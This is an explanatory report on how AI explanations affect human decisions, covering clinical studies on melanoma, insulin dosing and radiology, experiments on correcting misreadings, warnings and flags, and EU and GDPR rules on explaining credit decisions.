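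### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

The skin cancer study by Chanda and colleagues comes closer to testing whether vague images are to blame. The researchers asked 14 dermatologists to mark the features that distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles on 3,611 images, then trained a neural network to find those features. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, and its explanation names each feature and outlines it on the image.

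In the main study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a person identifies correctly.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
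| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly helped, but the explanation added less than a percentage point (p = 0.34). The explanation did make clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often (p = 0.009). This increase was larger when the AI was wrong, at 4.8 points, but the confidence interval ran from a decrease of 1.2 points to an increase of 10.9. The result falls well short of proving that clear explanations mislead doctors, but it also gives no reason to think they protect patients from the AI's mistakes.

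Chanda and colleagues report that clinicians' trust rose by an average of 17.5% and their confidence by 12.3% when explanations accompanied the AI's diagnoses. The average ratings changed much less, with trust going from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8. The percentages are probably larger because the paper averages the percentage changes for individual images, so a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the system.

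In the final phase, the system showed its certainty in each diagnosis. Clinicians' trust was practically the same when certainty was high (a trust score of 6.95) as when it was low (6.96). They trusted the system more when its reasons for diagnosing melanoma overlapped with their own, although the correlation was weak. Such agreement is little help when the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake.

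Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, did best of any experience group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy dropped the most when they also saw explanations. Those who regularly discussed dermatoscopy with colleagues gained more from the explanations. Explanations in expert vocabulary may mostly help people who already use that vocabulary, though the correlation between experience and benefit was only 0.2.

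### The right insulin dose for absurd reasons

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, describe their system, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten inputs that influenced each dose most, such as recent blood glucose readings. To test a different kind of failure, they corrupted the explanations but left the recommended doses unchanged.

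Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 recorded cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and an explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with doses set by three specialists. The average error fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation. The total improvement was statistically significant, but the part added by the explanation was not. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10.

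The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases so that inputs appeared with other inputs' contributions. Experts confirmed that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, and nobody warned the clinicians. The explanations helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience.

The result fits the experiments on misplaced heatmaps and wrong architectural features, but it comes from eight people and ten cases. The measure of benefit also combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a junior doctor who reads an absurd reason and becomes less sure of the dose would lower the score, even though doubt is a sensible reaction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many patients would have received a worse dose.

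The normal explanations in this study are also a problem because specialists reviewed early versions and helped the researchers write rules that made them fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3 and his blood glucose after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically wrong. After the researchers added a rule, the explanation showed it as a reason for a higher dose.

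The rule changed how the software calculated the explanation, but not the model that recommended the dose. If the original explanation was wrong, the rule corrected it. But if the model did lower the dose in response to rising glucose, the rule hid a dangerous fault from the people who could have caught it. The specialists rated 74.3% of the listed reasons as fully correct in the final version, up from 52.5%. This shows that the explanations became more coherent, but not that they became more faithful to the model.

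### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which might solve the problem of vague images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching series, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan per patient.

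A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an old model by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. A third group saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct any of GPT-4's errors.

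| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (p = 0.150) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first one listed | +2.5 points (p = 0.446) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

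Step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points above the single diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 above the list of five (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians judge whether the advice is right. The list may have hurt because it looked complete. They suggest that a doctor given five options is less likely to think of a sixth.

The last column supports only part of their conclusion. Radiologists accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five, but no fewer than with a single diagnosis and little explanation. Compared with that simpler advice, the reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses without making them better at catching mistakes. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and the figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from only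 four cases.

Some of the gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave it one more correct diagnosis out of 20 (5 percentage points) than asking for a single answer. The researchers therefore separately analyzed the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues object that this analysis removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors, accuracy was still higher with step-by-step reasoning than with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016).

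A hospital choosing between these formats may care less about why one led to better diagnoses than about how much better they were, since it would get the diagnoses and the reasoning together. But the experiment is poor evidence that doctors can use a written rationale to detect errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format that increased agreement with it would tend to raise accuracy. As with other language models, GPT-4's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis.

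### Fifty-one studies and six tests of safety

These experiments could be unusual, so it helps to look at the wider literature. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed studies up to November 2025 in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They found 51. Most reported good news about understanding and trust, but few had directly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice:

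| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Many of the studies are too small or weak to rely on. About two thirds had ten or fewer participants, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias and only eight studies as having a low risk. Some of the results showing better decisions also combine the effect of the AI's advice with that of its explanation.

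One of the eight better studies measured the effect of the AI's explanations separately from the effect of its predictions. The 35 neurosurgeons in it read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding saliency maps raised accuracy only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the maps were changes for the worse. In another of the eight, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the AI harder to understand and lowered accuracy.

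In the second study with a negative result for safety, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss a larger experiment, which they excluded because people had designed its explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers reduced how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

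Both positive results for safety came from systems that made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The reviewers consider example-based explanations more promising than saliency maps for this reason. They may be right, but the two studies had only 10 and 16 participants. The strongest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, who were not medical experts.

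The review cannot have included Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with 457 clinicians, because the largest study it covered had 118 participants. Adding that experiment would strengthen the case that saliency maps offer little protection against a biased model.

### What happens on a hospital ward

Vignettes let researchers give many clinicians the same patient and the same wrong advice, which would be impossible or unethical on a ward. But Nagendran and colleagues note that even their simulated room left out much of real practice, such as watching a patient over time and talking to colleagues. A second opinion or another blood test might catch an error that a lone clinician missed in a vignette. A tired doctor with ten patients waiting, though, might check the advice less carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

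The proportion of bad advice is also artificial. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI predictions came from biased models. A doctor who sees one serious error a month may grow less watchful, or may learn over the years which kinds of patients the AI tends to misdiagnose. A session with a handful of vignettes can't show either effect. It also measures wrong diagnoses rather than harm to patients, and some wrong diagnoses do little harm because the treatment would have been the same.

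Evidence from clinical practice is scarce, at least for medical images. Ud Din and colleagues classified only four of the 51 studies they reviewed as tests in real or nearly real clinical work. In the only one they describe as a real-time deployment, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's reading of chest X-rays, with heatmaps, while they assessed patients for COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. This protected them from the AI's errors, but it also meant they did not benefit from its high accuracy.

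Another of the four reported better diagnoses at three medical centres. A third, in six hospitals, tested explanations that pointed out anatomical landmarks in pregnancy ultrasound scans. Clinicians found the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases, but this figure measures their opinion rather than their decisions. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they got better at judging the AI or stopped reading the explanations, and the reviewers found almost no information on patient outcomes.

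The review doesn't cover tools that work from patient records rather than images, such as the insulin system and sepsis alerts, which warn staff when a patient's vital signs and test results suggest sepsis. It therefore can't show whether explanations make such alerts safer. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used the insulin system since December 2022, but He and colleagues tested its effect on clinicians with 40 old cases. Their study shows how eight people responded to the system's explanations, but it didn't test whether the explanations led to better doses for patients on the hospital's wards.

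## Matching explanations to readers and correcting misreadings

A lender can prevent some out-of-scope inferences by finding out what people need to decide before choosing what to show them. It has to correct the rest after they happen. Advice on choosing explanations comes mostly from expert judgement, but researchers have tested several kinds of correction in experiments.

### Starting with the decision

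The loan applicant with 4 years in work, 5 missed payments and a score of 33 has to decide whether to contest the rejection, apply again later or try another lender. To find out what would help her, the lender should ask rejected applicants what they want to know. She would probably ask whether her records are correct and what would have been enough for approval.

Once the lender knows the questions, it can look for a method that answers them. SHAP is a poor choice because it would show her how far she is from an average applicant. A counterfactual answers her question about approval by showing that she would have got the loan with 3 missed payments instead of 5. To check her records, she needs only a list of the data the lender used, not an explanation method. The Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?*, an article based on the work of a German expert group on consumer information,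 suggests that a simple overview of stored data can also help users of health apps find errors.

But she cannot undo a missed payment. The article recommends telling people about changes they can make, and notes that these depend on their circumstances. For example, only some employees can negotiate a higher salary. Suppose the lender counts only payments missed in the last three years, and two of the applicant's five will be too old to count ten months from now. If she misses no more payments, she will then have only three that count and reach at least 39 points. The lender could give her that date instead.

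The Lamarr Institute also suggests a digital form in which people change their own data and see the result. Such a form can show the combined effect of changing several inputs, which separate ICE curves cannot. For example, with the 6-point penalty in force, the applicant could enter 5 years and 3 missed payments and see her correct score, 41. The form would not show which input had lowered her score most.

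Whichever explanation the lender picks should state the limits that matter for the applicant's decision. A note under the counterfactual could read: "These changes would have been enough. They may not be the main reasons for our decision." The lender then has to test what applicants conclude from it, because a note that seems clear to its writer may still confuse them.

### Who needs which explanation

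Plattform Lernende Systeme advises starting with the intended reader. In the white paper behind that advice, *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025), Samek and Schmid ask who needs an explanation, what it should explain, what it is for and how to provide it. They also warn that people don't always need one. A blind person can trust a guide dog without knowing how it recognises a zebra crossing, because its trainers prepared it well and it does its job reliably. A loan officer might likewise gain more from knowing how often the system is wrong than from any attribution.

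The white paper divides readers by what they want. Developers and AI researchers look for faults in a model, mostly during training, so they need faithful explanations from several methods that complement each other. Consumers want to know whether they can trust an output and what they can do about it, so their explanations should be simple. Product managers, auditors and specialists such as doctors want some of both. Applied to the loan model, the advice looks like this:

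| Reader and need | Suitable explanation | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: decide whether the model is fit for use | The full formula or, if the model is too complex to read, attributions and ICE curves for many applicants | An input with no obvious link to repayment must be a fault |
| Loan officer: decide whether to follow the advice on one application | The attribution, with a description of the reference sample, beside the applicant's file and the system's error rate for similar cases | A sensible reason means that the advice is right |
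| Applicant: decide whether to contest the rejection or apply again | A list of the data used and a few changes she can make | The inputs she would have to change are the main reasons for the rejection |

People who share a purpose may still need different explanations. Samek and Schmid describe seven fictional users, including a hospital doctor and an auditor who certifies AI systems, and put both in the mixed group. The doctor has little time and no deep knowledge of AI, so he wants an explanation he can understand at a glance. The auditor has a computer science degree and wants measurements of how good the explanations are. The loan officer's needs are closer to the doctor's, even though she and the auditor both have to judge whether a system deserves trust.

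Another of the seven, Tobias, asks his bank why it refused him a loan and receives a counterfactual. According to the white paper, he can now see which factors were decisive and how they would have to change. The counterfactual shows him a set of changes that would have been enough to get the loan, but "decisive" could easily suggest that these factors mattered most. Most of the people interviewed about Alex's credit score made that mistake. If specialists can describe a counterfactual this loosely, bank staff who write notes for customers probably will too.

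Samek and Schmid also suggest judging explanations differently for different readers, since faithfulness may matter most to developers, while consumers need something they can understand and use. This reasonably describes what people notice, but consumer explanations should be tested for faithfulness as well as clarity. The applicant cannot check whether an explanation reflects the model, so somebody at the bank has to do it for her.

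### Telling people why a conclusion fails

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, after nine interviews in which people kept their misreadings even when the right explanation was on the screen. A language model identifies what the user wants to know, then compares the question with a prepared description of the explanation on display. The description covers the explanation's purpose, how the software produces it and which conclusions it cannot support.

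If the explanation covers the question, the chatbot answers from it. Otherwise, the chatbot says why the explanation is not enough and adds one that is. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which input mattered most, the chatbot would say that the curve only shows the effect of changing one input, and then show a feature attribution. Ordinary software calculates these explanations from the actual model, so the language model does not have to make up numbers.

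The design follows research on how people give up misconceptions. Presenting only the correct information often leaves the old belief in place. Readers are more likely to change their minds if a text identifies the mistake, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative.

The researchers tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Participants saw either feature attributions or ICE curves for credit card customers. Some got only the explanation, with a brief note on what it showed. Others also used a limited chatbot that told them why the explanation could not answer a question but offered no other explanation. The rest used the full Navigator. Everyone with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two customers.

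The chatbot then disappeared, and all participants answered ten questions about two new customers. The explanation gave enough information to answer only four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Explanation and note | Limits stated by chatbot | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
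| Feature attribution, six questions it left open | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, six questions they left open | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Each step from left to right was statistically significant. The low scores in the first column also show that a brief note on what an explanation does show is not enough to stop people from reading too much into it.

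Total scores could rise just because people answered "cannot tell" more often. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 60%, more than people without a chatbot did. But with the Navigator, accuracy also rose on the questions that the explanations did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the feature attribution and by 13.4 points for the ICE curves, so people had become better at telling these questions from the ones the explanations did not answer.

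(The totals for feature attribution don't quite match their parts. With four answerable questions and six open ones, 67.6% and 28.7% average 44.3%, not 49.3%, and the Navigator's two figures average 71.6%, not 76.0%. The improvement is about 27 points either way.)

Some of the gain may have come from spending longer with the explanations. People without a chatbot finished the whole study in about 10 minutes, compared with about 16 for those with one. But the two chatbot groups chatted for similar lengths of time (6.4 and 7.4 minutes), so extra time is less likely to explain the difference between them. People seem to benefit from seeing where the answer can be found as well as why the explanation in front of them lacks it.

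It is less certain that the statement of limits is necessary, because no group received the additional explanation without it. The case for including it rests on the interviews. Participants answered the questions straight after the chat, so the test did not measure whether they would remember the lesson a month later. Even with the full Navigator, participants drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the open questions.

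The test did not measure decisions either. A loan officer who learns that a steeper curve does not mean a more important input may still approve the wrong loan, and an applicant who knows what her attribution leaves out may still make a poor plan.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is much easier to provide than a chatbot. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments built around an invented disease. Participants judged whether tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. They sorted 60 samples with the help of a simulated AI, which gave labels but no explanations, and then 25 more without it. The AI mislabelled ten of the 60, always those with the same 60-to-40 split of colours.

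In the first experiment, 175 students either read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or got neither message. The two later experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged samples of the type that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment and message | While the AI gave advice | Afterwards, without AI |
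|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: no message | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Second: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning, never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment is the best evidence for warnings, since warned participants made significantly fewer mistakes. But in the third experiment, the same warning on the same task made hardly any difference while the AI was giving advice. Both groups with AI made far more mistakes than people who worked alone.

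Vicente and Matute think the warning still gave some protection in the third experiment after the AI was gone. By then, warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never had AI advice, while unwarned participants did. This evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made the fewest mistakes, but not significantly fewer than those who read "80% correct".

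The task was also too easy to show whether warnings have a downside. People rarely made mistakes when the AI was right, whatever they had read. In a harder task, such as judging loans, a warning might make people reject good advice as well as bad.

### Flags in place of recommendations

Developers can also change how they present the advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or contact the police, and the researchers told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

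The call summaries described the man as white or African-American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim. The researchers varied these details at random, so the same emergency could appear with different descriptions of the man. Without AI, participants showed no significant bias in either direction.

Other participants got advice from a language model. In one version, the researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants saw the advice either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for a risk of violence.

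Biased recommendations made people's decisions biased. Clinicians' odds of choosing to call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. At the first ratio, a clinician who called the police on 30% of white men would call them on about 40% of African-American men. The ratios for other participants were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience offered no clear protection against the bias.

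With flags from the same biased model, neither group showed a significant bias. This looks like an easy solution, but people may simply have paid less attention to the flags. The researchers also measured how much the AI's advice to call the police, or its flag, raised the odds that a person would call them:

| Advice | Clinicians | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 times | 2.87 times |
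| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 times | 3.82 times |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 times | 1.18 times (not significant) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 times (not significant) | 0.99 times (not significant) |

Participants without clinical training hardly responded to either kind of flag, so the flags could do little to bias or help them. The clinicians' results are more encouraging, since they responded to flags from the unbiased model but not the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have pointed to the police too often to seem credible. If so, clinicians might not notice a bias that affects fewer cases.

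The experiment compared how people treated different men but did not score their decisions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether flags would help a loan officer approve the right applications. Flags would at least leave her to judge whether 5 missed payments justify a rejection.

### Training, and deciding before seeing the advice

A general warning leaves out where the AI goes wrong. In the first experiment on warnings, students who received no message estimated at the end that 22.3% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 16.7%, yet they had copied the most mistakes. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed did not help them enough with the samples it got wrong.

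Training could fill this gap by showing people examples of the system's typical mistakes. A loan officer who has seen it misjudge several applicants with interrupted careers would know when to look more closely. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less afterwards, but they warn that a bad start can also make people too reluctant to use it. Training should therefore consider the order of the examples as well as their content.

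The Navigator test is also a small trial of training, since people learned from the chatbot and then had to manage without it. Its results suggest that people can learn in a few minutes what an explanation doesn't settle, but not whether this also makes them better at rejecting wrong advice. The tutoring experiment can't answer that question either, because all its participants had the same training.

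Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is appealing because it gives them their own answer to compare with the advice. In the third experiment on warnings, people who worked alone misjudged only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Those who worked with the AI saw each sample and the AI's label at the same time. If they had written down their own answer first, most would have started with the right one on these samples.

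They might not have kept their answer, though. The bird experts named each species before seeing the AI's suggestion, but they often gave up a right answer when the AI's photographs matched its wrong suggestion. Intensive-care doctors and journalists also decided first in their experiments. None of these studies compared deciding first with seeing the advice from the start, so they can't show how much the order helps. Deciding first also takes longer, and it could make people stick with a wrong first answer.

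### What a test should measure

The Navigator test measured what people concluded from explanations but not what they decided. The experiments on warnings and flags measured decisions, but no participant saw an explanation. Satisfaction ratings are the easiest to collect but measure neither, so a lender would need to measure both conclusions and decisions to find out whether an explanation suits its readers.

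In the Navigator test, people who had used the full version were much better at recognising what an explanation left open, but they did not rate the explanation as significantly easier to understand than people without a chatbot did. People who had learned the limits of a feature attribution, without getting another explanation, rated it as significantly less detailed than people who had only read the note, even though the attribution contained the same amount of detail in both cases. A lender that chose its explanations by customer ratings might therefore drop the statement of limits.

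People can also rate an AI highly while making bad decisions with it. In all three experiments on warnings, participants who copied more of the AI's mistakes tended to rate it as more helpful, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.47. The mistakes may not have caused the higher ratings, since people who already trust AI may be more likely both to follow it and to praise it. But a manager who took high ratings as a sign that people were using the AI safely would have been wrong.

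Xuan and colleagues recommend including questions that an explanation cannot answer and offering "cannot tell from this explanation" as a response. For the applicant's attribution of −4 and −9, a lender could ask which input lowered her score more relative to the average applicant, which the attribution shows. It could also ask whether two more years in work would have got her the loan, which can't be determined from the attribution. The lender should report results for the two kinds of question separately, because someone who always answers "cannot tell" would still get credit in a combined score.

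How to test an explanation's effect on decisions depends on the reader. Loan officers should see both correct and wrong advice, and some should see it without an explanation, so the lender can measure what the explanation adds. Applicants have no advice to accept or reject, so the lender could instead ask them what they would do next and run each plan through the model. An applicant who plans to wait until she has the average 6 years in work would fail this test, even if she found the explanation clear.

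The people in the test should also resemble the real readers. Colleagues from the data science team may know what a reference sample is, so their success would be weak evidence that applicants would understand the explanation. Even a test with typical readers measures only a first encounter, while an officer might use the same screen every day for years. The lender would have to repeat the test to find out whether the officer still checks the explanation.

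### What tailoring can hide

A simpler explanation leaves things out, and a person may need the missing part to defend themselves. Suppose the lender deducts 4 points from everyone who lives in a certain district. A man who lives there has 6 years in work and 4 missed payments, so he scores 40 + 12 − 12 − 4 = 36 and the lender rejects him. His counterfactual correctly shows that he would have got the loan with 3 missed payments. But it leaves out the deduction, without which he would have scored 40 and got the loan with the record he has.

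The lender might have left out his address for a good reason, since people cannot easily move house to get a loan. But showing only the changes he can make hides the fact he would most want to contest. The list of data used would at least show him that his address was in the calculation, though not how much it counted against him.

Even a complete explanation of their own cases might not reveal discrimination to applicants, because they cannot see how the lender treats other people. The Lamarr Institute notes that discrimination is hard to detect from individual cases. It recommends giving research institutes, anti-discrimination bodies and other organisations access to the data and explanations, and letting consumers complain to independent bodies. It also argues that companies must not shift responsibility for the ethical use of AI onto consumers. A lender can therefore send applicants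 a short letter, as long as they can ask for more information and someone independent can examine the whole model.

Tailoring could also lead a lender to tell people what they like to hear, though the evidence for this is indirect. People can give higher satisfaction ratings to an explanation that leaves out its limits, and the makers of the insulin system changed some explanations to fit medical knowledge without changing the doses. A loan officer who believes that people with short employment histories are bad borrowers would probably welcome an explanation that lists employment length first, regardless of what the model relied on.

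One safeguard is to adapt the choice and wording of explanations to each reader, but never the calculation. The Navigator works roughly this way. Software produces the numbers, and the language model chooses among explanations and describes them. The wording still needs checking, because Pratama and Tseng found that a language model can misdescribe correct numbers.

### When one screen has several readers

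An officer may show an applicant the explanation on her screen or copy it into a rejection letter. The applicant, who has never heard of the reference sample, then reads an explanation made for someone who knows it. One person's needs also change. Samek and Schmid describe a product manager who would want different explanations when concerned with customer satisfaction and when concerned with costs.

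They suggest letting people choose the format and level of detail, which would help those who know what they are missing. But a menu of formats could fail as the dashboard about Alex's score did, where people often used their favourite explanation for everything. Starting from a person's question, as the Navigator does, seems more promising, although Xuan and colleagues tested it with one explanation at a time and mostly non-technical people.

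For the loan model, the simplest approach would be to produce separate outputs for the officer and the applicant from the same calculation. The officer would see the attribution beside the applicant's file, and the applicant would get a letter listing her data and the changes she could make. If the lender can produce only one version, it should write it for the applicant, because she may have only the letter, while the officer can ask a colleague what a number means.

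## What the law requires explanations to achieve, and for whom

The law specifies some of the people who should get an explanation, so a lender can't decide this entirely for itself. European Union (EU) law covers the lender's staff and the people they make decisions about. American law on medical software distinguishes health professionals from patients. The rules also differ in what these readers should be able to do with an explanation.

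### The bank and its loan officer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, such as the lender's model, and many medical devices that contain AI. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

The central requirement of Article 13, as quoted by Fresz and colleagues, is that the design of a high-risk system must enable deployers to "interpret a system's output". The provider must also supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The article doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method.

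Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system, in this case the loan officer. The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables her to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The word "correctly" sets a demanding standard. An officer who thinks "years employed: −4" means that time in the job counts against the applicant has misinterpreted the output, however clear it seemed to her. But the provider's duty is to make correct interpretation possible, so her mistake alone would not show that the provider had broken the law. Article 26 separately requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

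The bank's directors may need explanations too. Under German company law, directors who base a decision on a model's recommendation remain responsible for it and may have to compensate the company for losses. Fresz and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about models that nobody can explain. Some accept them if the company monitors them properly and the results are correct, while others think a director who relies on one makes an unfounded decision and breaches the duty of care. Fresz and colleagues describe the director's task as a plausibility check. This check is a modest safeguard because wrong advice can also come with a plausible explanation.

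### The applicant, and the new dates

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer's explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

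An attribution covers only part of what the law requires. The applicant's attributions of −4 and −9 explain her score of 33, but the officer made the decision, perhaps partly because of something else in the file. The bank would also have to tell her how the officer used the score and what else affected the decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

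Even then, a system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can also limit some requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The regulation's explanation of the delay mentions only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in any of them. On that reading, it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed sections. A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 today could expect the bank to dispute that it applies yet.

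Article 4 still imposes an AI-literacy duty, but a weaker one. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones. A bank could probably meet this duty with a short course for its loan officers, even if some of them still misread minus signs afterwards, and the duty doesn't require it to teach customers.

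### Why a formula is not enough

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives some people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what they can expect in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The firm that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which did not explain the refusal. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to tell her more, the firm went to court and argued that the rest was a trade secret.

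An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the year around her own score, so that she could check the firm's account.

The Court of Justice reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The firm therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court also ruled that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

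The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The firm had to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, and a clear account of a different calculation, such as the one that had produced the favorable score, would not have satisfied the Court.

For credit scoring, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. People have a separate right to see their data, which lets them check it for errors.

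The suggestion could allow a lender to choose a misleading counterfactual. For example, the man who lost 4 points because of his district could be given one that doesn't mention his address. He could argue that the lender had left out a principle it actually applied, but the Court left it to national courts to judge what is sufficient.

A formula can still be useful to someone else. Fresz and colleagues cite legal researchers who argue that proper scrutiny requires disclosure of the model itself, not just an explanation of it. The ruling partly allows for this by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was incompatible with this case-by-case approach.

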